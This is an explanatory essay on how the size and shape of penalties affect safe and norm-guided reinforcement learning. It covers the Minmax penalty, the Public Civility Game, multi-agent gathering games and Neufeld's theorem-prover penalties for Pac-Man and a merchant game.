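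According to an earlier version of the theorem, any penalty above this threshold makes the best policy as safe as possible, and any smaller penalty fails to do so, whatever the task rewards are. The second claim is wrong, as adding a route to the chain shows. If the agent can also go directly from the start to the goal for a reward of −1, the longest route still takes two moves, so D, K and the threshold of 2 stay the same. But with a penalty of 1.5, the direct route returns −1, the route through the middle state returns −2 and the unsafe state returns −1.5. The agent takes the direct route and is perfectly safe, although the penalty is below the threshold. The smaller penalty is enough because the agent compares the unsafe state with the best safe route, while the threshold is calculated from the slowest route.

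The 2024 version gives a lower and an upper bound for the Minmax penalty and no longer treats the formula as exact. It also shows that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large environment. A designer who uses the upper bound gets a penalty that works but may be much larger than necessary.

In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, the latest version of the work (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty, so the algorithm doesn't need to calculate D and K. This works with any algorithm that estimates state values and adds no settings to tune. Because the estimates include penalties the agent has already received, the lowest value tends to fall when the environment is dangerous, which increases the penalty. But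 the theorem's guarantee does not extend to estimates made during learning.

### Lava and hazards

The team first tested the method on a small grid where an agent starts next to lava and has to reach a goal. They varied the slip probability, the chance that a random action replaces the one the agent chose. With no slipping, a fairly small learned penalty was enough for the agent to consistently avoid the lava and reach high returns. With more slipping, the learned penalty grew and the agent took a longer route, away from the lava. Its failure rate still rose, because it could slip into the lava before it had moved away from the start. No penalty can prevent that, so a failure rate above zero doesn't show that the penalty was too small.

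The larger test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate signals for task performance and safety. A simple robot has to reach a goal without touching the hazards on the way. In the team's harder version, touching a hazard ends the episode and counts as a failure. Taking more than 1,000 steps also counts as a failure. They added the Minmax penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They compared this with plain TRPO and two constrained methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, both with a safety budget of zero.

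All three comparison methods earned high returns but kept a relatively high failure rate. Their episodes were short, which suggests that the robot headed for the goal and often hit something. With the Minmax penalty, the robot failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its returns were lower because the task rewards movement towards the goal, and a detour delays or reduces that reward.

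The result depends partly on ending the episode at the first hazard. In the original task, the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on, so the theorem's conditions don't hold. For that task, the team applied the penalty at every step the robot spent in a hazard. The robot was still safer than those trained with the comparison methods, but it struggled to do the task while staying safe. In a simpler task with a pillar in the way, random disturbances made little difference to safety or return.

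### Large penalties and slow learning

Choosing an enormous penalty would spare the designer this calculation, but it can slow the agent's learning. In the four-state chain, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that too small a penalty can leave the agent unsafe, while too large a penalty can make it take longer to learn. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off when they fixed C by hand. A larger C led to substantially fewer violations during training, but the robot was slower to learn to move well.

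A large penalty can make a Q-learning agent avoid a good square after one accident. Suppose the agent moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the penalty is 1,000, and a rare gust of wind blows the agent into the lava from an otherwise good square. The estimate for that action drops by about 100 points. Even if nothing goes wrong again, the error takes 44 more visits to shrink below 1 point. The agent will probably avoid the square in the meantime, so those visits may never happen. With a penalty of 10, the same accident lowers the estimate by about 1 point.

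Neural networks add a further problem because a change meant for one state also alters the estimates for others. Massiani and colleagues' proof requires the values of safe and doomed states to be independent, and they leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for agents built on neural networks. They expect the smallest penalty that works to be best in practice, although in theory any larger one would also work.

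Many algorithms are not designed to find the policy the theory describes, because they add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation, to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a bonus no finite penalty exactly reproduces a strict ban. The agent chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their values, so an unsafe action becomes rarer as its value falls but never disappears. If the bonus has weight 1 and the unsafe action is worth 5 points less than the safe one, the agent takes it about once for every 148 times it takes the safe one. With a gap of 10 points, it does so about once for every 22,000. Above a certain finite penalty, however, the most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can train with randomness and then have the agent always take its most likely action. In the paper's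 experiments, the randomness bonus also kept the agent further from the edge of a cliff, because squares near the edge have fewer safe actions, and this generally made it more resistant to disturbances. Thomas and colleagues trained their robots with an algorithm of this kind, which is another reason the bound on C does not strictly apply to those robots.

The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose an agent earns x points for driving at speed x, the speed limit is 1, and the penalty is w times the square of the excess. The best speed is 1 + 1/(2w), which is over the limit for every finite w. If the penalty is instead w times the excess, the agent stays exactly at the limit when w is greater than 1. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different method for safe learning, states more generally that smooth penalties usually match the original constraint only as their weight goes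 to infinity, and that large weights make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

The penalty weight needed also depends on the cost it multiplies, as with the multiplier in the garden. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports experiments on a grid with holes in which a lower cost for falling in required a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour.

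### When no policy is safe enough

An infinite penalty can ensure safety only if some policy can avoid it. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models to reason within a cost limit, proves that violations vanish as the penalty grows if the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with a finite return. If every policy breaks the limit, every return is minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between policies. The paper suggests setting the limit at a level that a model trained by imitation already meets on nearly all of its correct answers, so that at least one acceptable policy is known to exist.

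The agent on the slippery lava grid can't be certain of avoiding the lava. A very large finite penalty still ranks the policies, but the ranking is nearly lexicographic, with safety first. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* addresses planning problems of this kind, where the agent can't always avoid getting permanently stuck. It points out that tuning a failure penalty controls the balance between safety and efficiency only indirectly. Whoever sets the penalty doesn't know what success rate it will produce until the problem is solved.

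All these calculations also start from a finished list of unsafe states. If someone leaves a hazard off the list, the agent has no reason to avoid it, and a larger penalty may even push the agent towards it, as it pushed the garden agent to the side gate. The Minmax penalty also treats all listed states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. A designer could reduce the penalty for the vase, but the bound guarantees safety only for penalties above it, so the agent may then learn to break the vase.

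## The Public Civility Game: calculating the weight of an ethical penalty

The bounds in the lava problems rely on coarse facts about a task, such as its range of rewards, so they can give a much larger penalty than the task requires. If an environment is small and the designer knows it completely, a computer can compare the rewards of competing policies to find the smallest penalty that gives the right one the highest total reward. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) presents such a method and tests it on a toy problem about litter. The penalties represent moral requirements, and the agent also earns rewards for good deeds.

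### Garbage in the way

The Public Civility Game takes place on a small grid with two wastebaskets. Two agents start side by side at the bottom, and each has its own goal. Only the left agent learns. A piece of garbage lies directly in front of it. The right agent always walks forward, except on the first step, when it has a 50 per cent chance of staying still. The left agent has six actions. It can move forward, left or right, or push garbage in front of it in any of those directions.

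| Event | Task reward | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| The left agent reaches its goal | 20 | 0 |
| Any other step | −1 | 0 |
| It pushes the garbage into a wastebasket | – | 10 |
| It pushes the garbage onto the right agent | – | −10 |

The ethical reward has a normative component, which punishes breaches of moral requirements, and an evaluative component, which rewards praiseworthy acts. The distinction comes from moral philosophy, in which an act can be good to do but go beyond duty.

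*Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2022) gives a general recipe for writing such rewards. It defines a moral value as a set of norms, each prohibiting, permitting or requiring an action, together with a score between −1 and 1 for how far each action promotes the value. At each step the agent loses 1 point for every norm it breaks, either by doing something forbidden or by doing something else when a required action is available. It gains the action's score if that score is positive.

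The method turns labelled actions into numbers, but people still have to choose the labels. For this game, they labelled hitting the other agent with garbage as forbidden, using the wastebasket as praiseworthy, and dumping the garbage on an empty cell as neither. The penalty applies only when a push lands the garbage on the other agent, so leaving it directly in that agent's path goes unpunished. Someone with a stricter idea of civility might punish that too, and the method can't be used to determine who is right.

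### When a finite weight is enough

In this framework, an ethical policy achieves the highest possible normative and evaluative returns. An ethical-optimal policy is an ethical policy that earns at least as much task reward as any other ethical policy. In the game, an agent that bins the garbage and then wastes a step on the way to its goal follows an ethical policy, but not an ethical-optimal one.

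A single policy has to reach both maxima, and sometimes none can. If the agent had to hit its neighbour with the garbage to reach a wastebasket, it would have to choose between obeying the norm and doing the good deed. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, say they keep punishment and praise separate so that the agent doesn't accumulate good deeds while ignoring norms. But they then add the two with equal weight, so the protection comes from assuming that an ethical policy exists. Without that assumption, an agent could gain 10 points overall by committing one violation worth −10 to earn 20 for two good deeds.

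With the assumption, they prove the theorem that Neufeld relied on. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, there is a finite weight w such that every policy maximising

task return + w × ethical return

is ethical-optimal. To see why, compare the ethical-optimal policy, with task return V₀\* and ethical return Vₑ\*, to some unethical policy with returns V₀ and Vₑ. The ethical-optimal policy wins if

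w > (V₀ − V₀\*) / (Vₑ\* − Vₑ).

The denominator is positive because the unethical policy has a lower ethical return, so the threshold is finite. A finite environment has finitely many policies that pick a fixed action in each state, so their thresholds have a maximum, and with any weight above it, every unethical policy of this kind scores lower than an ethical one. Policies that choose actions at random can't score higher than the best fixed-action policy. The ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the weight adds the same amount to each, and the one with the highest task return scores highest.

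The proof requires a finite number of policies. If an agent could come arbitrarily close to full compliance, as a driver can exceed the speed limit by ever smaller amounts, the thresholds might have no maximum. This happened with the squared speeding penalty, which left the agent slightly over the limit at every finite weight.

### Finding the smallest weight

The algorithm first uses Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, to find which combinations of task return and ethical return the agent can achieve. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, the best return available from there. It updates that number by adding each action's reward to the discounted value of the next state and keeping the highest total. Convex Hull Value Iteration instead stores a set of pairs for each state, each with a task return and an ethical return, and discards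 the pairs that no weight would make best. If n policies remain, it takes roughly n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration.

The surviving pairs form the convex hull. The hull can be smaller than the Pareto front, but it always includes the ethical-optimal policy, because the theorem guarantees that some weight selects that policy.

The hull for the Public Civility Game has three policies. The table gives their combined scores at three weights, along with those of the time-wasting policy described above, which is not on the hull.

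| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | w = 0 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 1.12 |
| Regimented: never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.28 |
| Ethical: always use a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 | 2.03 | 2.29 |
| Ethical, with one wasted step | −0.59 | 2.4 | −0.59 | 0.85 | 1.11 |

The returns follow from the rewards and a discount factor of 0.7. The unethical policy reaches the goal in four steps, and its ethical return of −5 comes from a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 points at the start. The ethical policy takes six steps and bins the garbage on the fifth, when discounting reduces the 10-point reward to 2.4. The regimented policy's returns are consistent with an agent that uses a wastebasket half the time and otherwise reaches the goal in five steps without using one.

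The algorithm then picks the pair with the highest ethical return, breaking any tie by task return, and compares it with the runner-up on the hull, here the regimented policy. It doesn't need to check the others. The runner-up is the best choice at some lower weight, and as the weight rises it gains more than any policy with a lower ethical return, so none of those can overtake it. The ethical policy therefore wins once

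0.59 + 2.4w > 1.43 + 1.2w,

which gives w > 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used 0.71, so the agent loses 7.1 points for hitting its neighbour and gains 7.1 for using a wastebasket. They then trained an agent with Q-learning. In fewer than 1,500 episodes its returns settled at 0.59 and 2.4, exactly those of the ethical policy.

A weight of 0.53 would stop the agent from throwing garbage at its neighbour, but the weight must rise to 0.7 to make the good deed worthwhile as well. The 2022 version uses ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, which raises the smallest sufficient weight to 7 and leaves the penalty at about 7 points.

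The researchers look for the smallest weight to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) repeats this aim when it describes the method. But at the smallest weight, 0.71, the ethical policy beats the regimented one by only about 0.01 points. Q-learning can detect that difference in a tiny grid, but a less exact algorithm might not.

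The weight also depends on the task rewards. If reaching the goal were worth 40 points instead of 20, the smallest sufficient weight would be 1.3, and an agent trained with the old weight of 0.71 would go back to throwing garbage at its neighbour. The goal reward did not affect the threshold in the undiscounted garden, but here each step of delay shrinks the goal reward by 30 per cent, so the detour to the wastebasket loses more reward when the goal is worth more.

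### Two agents and a donation box

When several agents learn together, each agent's return depends on what the others do. The same group extended the method to multiple agents with the Ethical Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples on a 4 × 3 grid. Each needs 10 apples to survive, and if both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. They can also put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

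An agent loses 1 point at every step while it has too few apples to survive. It gains 1 for collecting an apple and loses 1 for donating one. The ethical rewards are 0.7 for donating a spare apple when the donation box has room and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough.

The method first finds a joint policy in which every agent ranks ethics strictly above its own task. It then fixes the behaviour of all agents but one, calculates the weight that this agent needs, and repeats the calculation for the others. All agents then use the largest of these weights. When the box held five apples, the weaker gatherer needed a weight of 2.6 and the stronger 1.6, so both trained with 2.6. For comparison, a donation yields a net gain only if 0.7w exceeds 1, so w must be at least 1.43.

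After training with the ethical rewards, both agents survived in all 50 test runs. Without them, the weaker agent died in 60 per cent of runs. The weight also depended on the size of the box, falling to 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for a box that holds fifteen.

A designer could train the agents to put ethics first without calculating a weight. The group calculates one because other people may train agents in the environment, with algorithms and priorities that its designer can't control. If the two rewards are combined into a single number, an agent can't ignore the ethical part.

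### Replacing exact calculation with deep learning

The calculation for several agents requires each agent to see the whole environment and have a best policy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The learning algorithm must also be guaranteed to find the best policy, which rules out the neural networks that larger games need. In 2025, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues dropped these conditions and applied the idea to a gathering game with five agents and more than 10⁶⁴ possible states (*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*).

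They first trained a reference policy that puts the ethical reward first. Then they searched for the weight by repeatedly halving an interval. They assumed that 0 was too small and 10 large enough, trained agents from scratch at the midpoint, and checked whether the agents' total ethical return came within 4 points of the reference. If it did, they tried a smaller weight, and otherwise a larger one. In a version with two good gatherers out of five, weights of 5 and 2.5 passed, while 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375 failed, so they chose 2.5. The six training runs averaged 70 million steps each, and the reference policy took another 80 million.

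As a final test, they trained new agents at the chosen weight, this time with each agent learning independently.

| | Two good gatherers | Four good gatherers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight found | 2.5 | about 1.72 |
| Runs in which all five survive, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |
| Runs in which all five survive, weight found | 100% | 98% |
| Average task return of the weak gatherers, reference policy | −7.8 | −7.9 |
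| Average task return of the weak gatherers, weight found | −9.8 | −18.1 |

Survival rates improved greatly, but the last two rows are less encouraging. In the version with four good gatherers, the weak gatherer did much worse than under the reference policy, probably because it spent longer short of apples. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the good gatherers had learned to collect apples faster, which left fewer for the others. Their test for a sufficient weight can't detect this because it uses only the total ethical return. For the same reason, a group could in principle pass the test by making up for broken norms with extra donations.

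Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, counted the broken norms directly. They used a similar game with five agents on a 16 × 32 map, where each agent sees only the 9 × 9 area around it. They trained one set of agents with a weight of 10 and another with a weight of 0, then calculated the weight above which the first set's behaviour would score higher than the second's. For one good gatherer, the two scores were −164.65 + 15.33w and −125.33 − 0.28w, which are equal when w is about 2.5. They added a small margin and trained agents at 2.6. All five agents survived in all 1,000 simulations, and none took an apple it didn't need. With a weight of 0, at least one agent died in every simulation.

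The paper acknowledges that deep learning may settle on an inferior policy, so the approximated weight is no longer the exact minimum and does not guarantee that agents trained with it will behave ethically. In the results, for example, the same good gatherer had a task return of −138.02 at a weight of 2.6 and a slightly higher ethical return than at 10, so the agents trained at 10 had not found the best ethical policy. Using the better returns in the comparison lowers the largest crossing point among the five agents to about 1.5, so the weight of 2.6 may be well above the minimum.

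In the interval search, weights of 5 and above reduced the agents' task returns and barely improved their ethical returns. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues add that very large weights can destabilise neural network training and make agents ignore their own task. All the approximate results come from variants of one game. The group says it wants to test other games, but researchers will first have to build them.

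### A correct weight for a misplaced penalty

The algorithm takes the ethical rewards as given, so it will find a weight even when they are wrong. In the garden, suppose the designer assigns −1 to the step through the front gate and forgets the side gate. The front path then has a task return of 6 and an ethical return of −1, the side path has 4 and 0, and the path around has 2 and 0. By the definitions above, the side path is ethical-optimal, although it crosses both flower beds, and the algorithm finds that any weight above 2 is enough. If the designer correctly assigns −1 to each flower bed, the agent goes around, but the algorithm finds the same threshold, so the designer cannot tell from the weight which specification is wrong.

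The gathering game has a subtler problem of this kind. An agent with plenty of apples can take one from the box, for a penalty of 1 ethical point, and put it back, for a reward of 0.7. It loses by doing this only because the designers made the reward for donating smaller than the penalty for taking. With a reward of 2, the agent could gain by repeatedly taking and returning the same apple, and a larger ethical weight would increase the gain. Strictly speaking, the game has no ethical policy even with the reward at 0.7, since an agent can always collect more praise by breaking the norm. The method still works there because the penalty and reward happen to add up to a negative number, which discourages the agent from doing this.

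Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. In their multi-agent work, they say that a wrong specification will produce agents that pursue it as if it were morally right, and that an ethics expert should oversee any real-world use. They also assume that the norms never contradict each other, which excludes moral dilemmas.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue for treating the two steps separately because a good specification can still fail. They point out that earlier researchers combined task and ethical rewards in a weighted sum without any guarantee, so the agent's behaviour depended heavily on the relative scale of the rewards. For example, when the goal is worth 40 points, the agent stops behaving ethically even though the ethical rewards are unchanged. Separating the steps also lets a designer keep the same moral rules in a new environment and recalculate only the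 weight, or replace the rules and keep the algorithm. Neufeld and two co-authors later built on the algorithm to rank several norms, as described below for the merchant game.

This is a good reason to study the weight separately, but it leaves the harder choice to someone else. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, recommends that researchers accept that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints. Neufeld's theorem prover is one attempt to do that.

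## Benevolent Pac-Man: a theorem prover decides which actions are punished

In the Public Civility Game, people labelled each of the agent's actions as forbidden, praiseworthy or neither, which is manageable with six actions and one piece of garbage. Neufeld wanted to replace the labelling with a procedure that can also handle norms that define terms, make exceptions and override one another. In Neufeld's method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, the designer writes the norms in a formal language. After each action during training, a theorem prover checks whether the action broke the norms, and the agent receives a penalty if it did.

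### Traffic rules for a theorem prover

The norms in the garden and the Public Civility Game were regulative, meaning that they forbid, require or permit something. The rules for a red light also need constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. A car's software chooses between actions like turning right, going straight and stopping. None of these is called "proceeding", so a ban on proceeding has no effect on the car until a constitutive norm defines which actions count as proceeding.

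Neufeld writes both kinds of norm in defeasible deontic logic. A deontic logic deals with obligation and permission, and "defeasible" means that a further fact can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule (→) holds without exception. A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something speaks against it. A defeater (⤳) proves nothing by itself but can block a defeasible rule, which makes it suitable for permissions. A designer could write the red-light rules like this:

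| Norm | Rule |
|---|---|
| It is forbidden to proceed at a red light | red ⇒ must not proceed |
| Going straight counts as proceeding | must not proceed ⇒ must not go straight |
| Turning right counts as proceeding | must not proceed ⇒ must not turn right |
| Turning right at a red light is permitted if it is safe | red and safe ⤳ may turn right |
| A turn is safe unless something shows otherwise | ⇒ safe |
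| Coming within a metre of an object is unsafe | object within a metre → not safe |

Suppose the light is red and nothing is near the car. The prover derives that the car must not proceed, and from this that it must not go straight. It can't derive that the car must not turn right, because the turn is safe and the permission blocks that step. If a cyclist is half a metre away, the turn is no longer safe, so the permission doesn't apply and the prover derives that turning right is forbidden. If the light is green, the prover derives no prohibition. A designer who prefers a two-metre margin can edit one rule, and the change applies at every junction.

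### From a game state to a penalty

Neufeld tested the method on Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects food pellets in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. After Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for 200 points each. Earlier researchers studied a "vegan" Pac-Man with a direct ban on eating ghosts. Neufeld gave Pac-Man a single duty, to be benevolent at all times, and two constitutive norms: eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The result should be the same as with the direct ban, but the prover has to derive the ban from an abstract duty.

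The program that does this reasoning comes from *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021), which used it as a filter on a trained agent. Neufeld later reused it to assign penalties. Suppose Pac-Man stands directly below a scared blue ghost and moves north.

1. A labelling function reports the relevant facts: where Pac-Man is, where the ghost is, and that the ghost is scared.
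2. The supervisor translates these labels into the logic and adds the norms. It also adds a rule that a ghost is in range to the north if it is within one cell of the place where a step north would take Pac-Man.
3. The prover starts from the duty to be benevolent and derives that eating a person is forbidden, and therefore that eating the blue ghost is forbidden. Moving north with a scared ghost in range counts as eating it, so moving north is forbidden.
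4. The agent receives the penalty for this state-action pair.

Neufeld calls the resulting reward signal a non-compliance function:

R(s, a) = p if the norms and the facts in state s prove that action a is forbidden, and 0 otherwise,

where p is any negative number. The time the prover needs grows only in proportion to the size of the rules and facts. The supervisor doesn't need to know where each action leads, only which labels hold in the present state.

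The range rule also decides where the penalty falls, and someone had to choose its margin of one cell, just as someone has to choose the metre at the junction. Neufeld and colleagues call their version "cautious" because it forbids any move that could reasonably end in eating a ghost, given that Pac-Man can't know where the ghost will go next. If the rule for standing still follows the same pattern, standing still is forbidden here too, since the ghost might step onto Pac-Man. The agent therefore loses points for some moves that harm no ghost.

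### What becomes of the magnitude

Neufeld proves that the size of p does not affect which policies are ethical, meaning that they have the highest possible norm return. A policy's norm return is p × N, where N is its expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. Because p is negative, the policy with the smallest N has the highest norm return, whether p is −1 or −1,000. Neufeld therefore sets p to −1.

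The theorem is consistent with the garden example, where a penalty of 3 on one flower bed had no effect but a penalty of 5 did. The theorem compares policies by their norm return alone, whereas the garden agent also had a task reward. How much the theorem helps depends on how the agent combines norm return with task reward.

Under scalarisation, the agent maximises its task return plus w × p × N, so only the product of the weight w and the penalty p matters. In the garden, the weight had to exceed 2 with a penalty of −1 per flower bed, and it would have to exceed 0.2 with a penalty of −10. Fixing p at −1 therefore still leaves the designer to decide how strongly to penalise, by choosing w. To find the weight, Neufeld refers to the method from the Public Civility Game.

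Under a strict lexicographic ordering, the size of the penalty does not matter, because multiplying all the violation scores by the same positive number never changes their order. The size does matter when the ordering uses a threshold. With a threshold of −2, an agent penalised 1 per violation may commit two violations, while an agent penalised 3 per violation may not commit any.

The theorem also assumes the same penalty for every violation. If a car has to hit either a traffic cone or a pedestrian, the non-compliance function gives −1 for each, so the agent chooses between them based on the task reward. To distinguish them, a designer needs two different penalties, whose ratio then affects what the agent does.

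The discount factor also matters. With γ at 0.9, two violations seven steps from now together weigh about 0.96, slightly less than one violation now. An agent that ranks norms strictly first will therefore choose the two later violations over one immediate violation, whatever the value of p.

### A thousand test games

The first experiment used a grid of 5 by 3 cells with 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost that moved at random. Pac-Man gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for losing and lost 1 per time step. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000 more. One agent learned from the game score alone. Two others also learned from penalties, one with scalarisation and one with the lexicographic ordering. These two learned the same policy and had identical results, so they share a row in the table.

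| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| No penalties, filter during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties, filter during play | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The penalties removed about five sixths of the violations, and the agents won more games than before. Neufeld doesn't explain the extra wins, but an agent with no reason to chase the ghost probably also runs into it less often when it is dangerous.

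But 142 ghosts in 1,000 games is a lot for an agent that is meant to rank the norm above everything else. With the filter on, the same agents ate one ghost in 1,000 games, so they almost always had a permitted move. Without the filter, they therefore ate ghosts mostly because of mistakes in what they had learned. The theorem about p describes the best policy, which the agents did not learn in 9,000 training games on a tiny grid.

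Neufeld then added a norm that explicitly permits eating the blue ghost and trained the agents again. Their results were identical to those of the agent without penalties, including the 0.851 ghosts per game. Adding this one line to the norms removed every penalty, without anyone having to search the states for them.

### A larger maze

A table of Q-values becomes unmanageable in a full-sized maze, so Neufeld estimated Q-values as a weighted sum of a few features for a larger maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The features included the distance to the nearest food pellet and the number of ghosts one step away. The agents trained for 300 games.

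| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Penalties, scalarised | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| No penalties, filter during play | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 0.002 | 0.041 |
| Both | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 0 | 0.021 |

Here the penalties worked about as well as the filter. Two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man in a corridor, and then he has to eat one of them whatever the filter does. Neufeld suggests the agents trained with penalties learned to avoid some of these traps. That is plausible, but the difference is only 34 ghosts eaten against 43 in 1,000 games, which could be chance.

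The table omits the lexicographic agent because it stayed in its starting position, where it could not break the norm, like the garden agent that waited on the doorstep. Approximate values probably made this worse, because estimated violation scores rarely tie, so the task reward rarely affects which action the agent chooses.

The agent's features caused a second failure. When Neufeld again permitted eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the scalarised agent kept avoiding both. It was penalised only for eating orange ghosts, but its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour, so it could not learn the difference. After Neufeld split that feature in two by hand, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. A correctly placed penalty is therefore of little use if the agent's features don't distinguish the punished states from the others. The filter avoided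 this problem because it uses the labels instead of the agent's features.

### When every option breaks a norm

Neufeld identified two situations that a single fixed penalty handles badly. One is a conflict between norms, such as when speeding is forbidden but a parent driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed. The designer can rank the second norm higher, and the prover then finds no violation. Neufeld considers this right for an emergency that nobody caused. But if the agent's own earlier choices led to the conflict, some penalty might teach it to avoid such situations. The method can't distinguish the two cases.

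The other is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when another norm has been broken. In a game that Neufeld used for later tests, a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. The merchant must not enter areas where bandits attack, and if attacked there, it must negotiate by unloading its goods. It cannot reach the market without crossing one of these areas. A merchant trained with the fixed penalty avoided the other area but fought the bandits in the unavoidable one. Fighting and unloading both brought a penalty of 1, because the merchant was already in a forbidden area, and fighting let it keep its goods.

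Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, first changed the definition of a violation. The earlier version penalised an action only if the prover could show that it was forbidden. This causes problems when there are several ways to comply. Suppose singing to the bandits counts as negotiating, as unloading does. The old translation turns the duty to negotiate into a duty to unload and a duty to sing, and since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each duty forbids the other action. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when the prover can show that something is obligatory but can't show that it is the case. Either unloading or singing is then enough to show that the merchant negotiates.

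The new definition also requires some rules to change. The Pac-Man norms define only one way for Pac-Man to fail to be benevolent, and nothing in them proves that he is benevolent. Under the new definition he would therefore break the norm at every step, even in an empty corridor, unless the designer adds a rule that he counts as benevolent until something shows otherwise.

The remedy for contrary-to-duty obligations is violation counting. The agent now chooses its action in three stages:

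1. Keep the actions with the best expected norm return.
2. Of these, keep the actions that break the fewest norms at this step.
3. Of these, take the action with the best expected task return.

A merchant that fights breaks two norms, one against being in the dangerous area and one requiring it to negotiate, while a merchant that unloads breaks only one. With this change the merchant unloaded its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it deliberately entered one that it could have avoided, because the other route led through two others.

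The agent counts violations only in the second stage because always taking the action with the fewest immediate violations could lead it to a state where it has to commit many more. But the norm return in the first stage gives −1 to any step with a violation, however many norms that step breaks. Discounting aside, a plan that breaks five norms in one step therefore scores higher than a plan that breaks one norm in each of two steps. The count also depends on how the designer words the norms. If the Pac-Man rules contained both the duty of benevolence and a separate ban on eating ghosts, each ghost eaten would count as two violations.

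An alternative is to make the penalty proportional to the seriousness of the violation. Neufeld mentions this but warns that it brings back the problem of scaling, since in a complex system of norms it is hard to predict how penalties of different sizes will affect behaviour. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work, along with norms that involve time, such as deadlines. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) does weight violations, but for choosing between decisions rather than for training. In its logic, norms can depend on what an agent believes, and the agent picks the decision with the smallest weighted sum of violations. The question of magnitude remains, because someone has to set the weights by deciding how bad one violation is compared with another.

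### Checking every case in advance

Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow and mostly repeats work, because the same labels keep coming up. Neufeld's normative filter is a table that the designer computes once, before training. It stores the number of violations the prover counts for each action under each combination of relevant labels. The agent then looks up its penalties in the table, which can also be used to block forbidden actions during play.

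For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds. Training for 3,000 episodes then took 21 milliseconds, compared with 4,542 when the prover ran at every step. Training time also fell by about 99.5 per cent in shorter runs.

The table doubles in size with each additional label that appears in the norms. With 20 labels, there are more than a million combinations for each action. Many never occur, such as a merchant being at home and at the market at once. Neufeld suggests leaving these out if the table gets too large, but then somebody has to know which combinations are impossible.

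### Advisers in place of a single set of rules

Neufeld's method needs one agreed set of norms, including their exceptions and priorities. But a taxi company and the police might accept the same ban on stopping in the road and disagree about when a taxi is exempt. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps Neufeld's two sets of Q-values, one for the task and one for violations, but replaces the theorem prover with a debate between advisers. Each adviser is a program that contains one party's arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which.

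The norm is one of the arguments in the debate. The procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the norm is accepted and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives −1.

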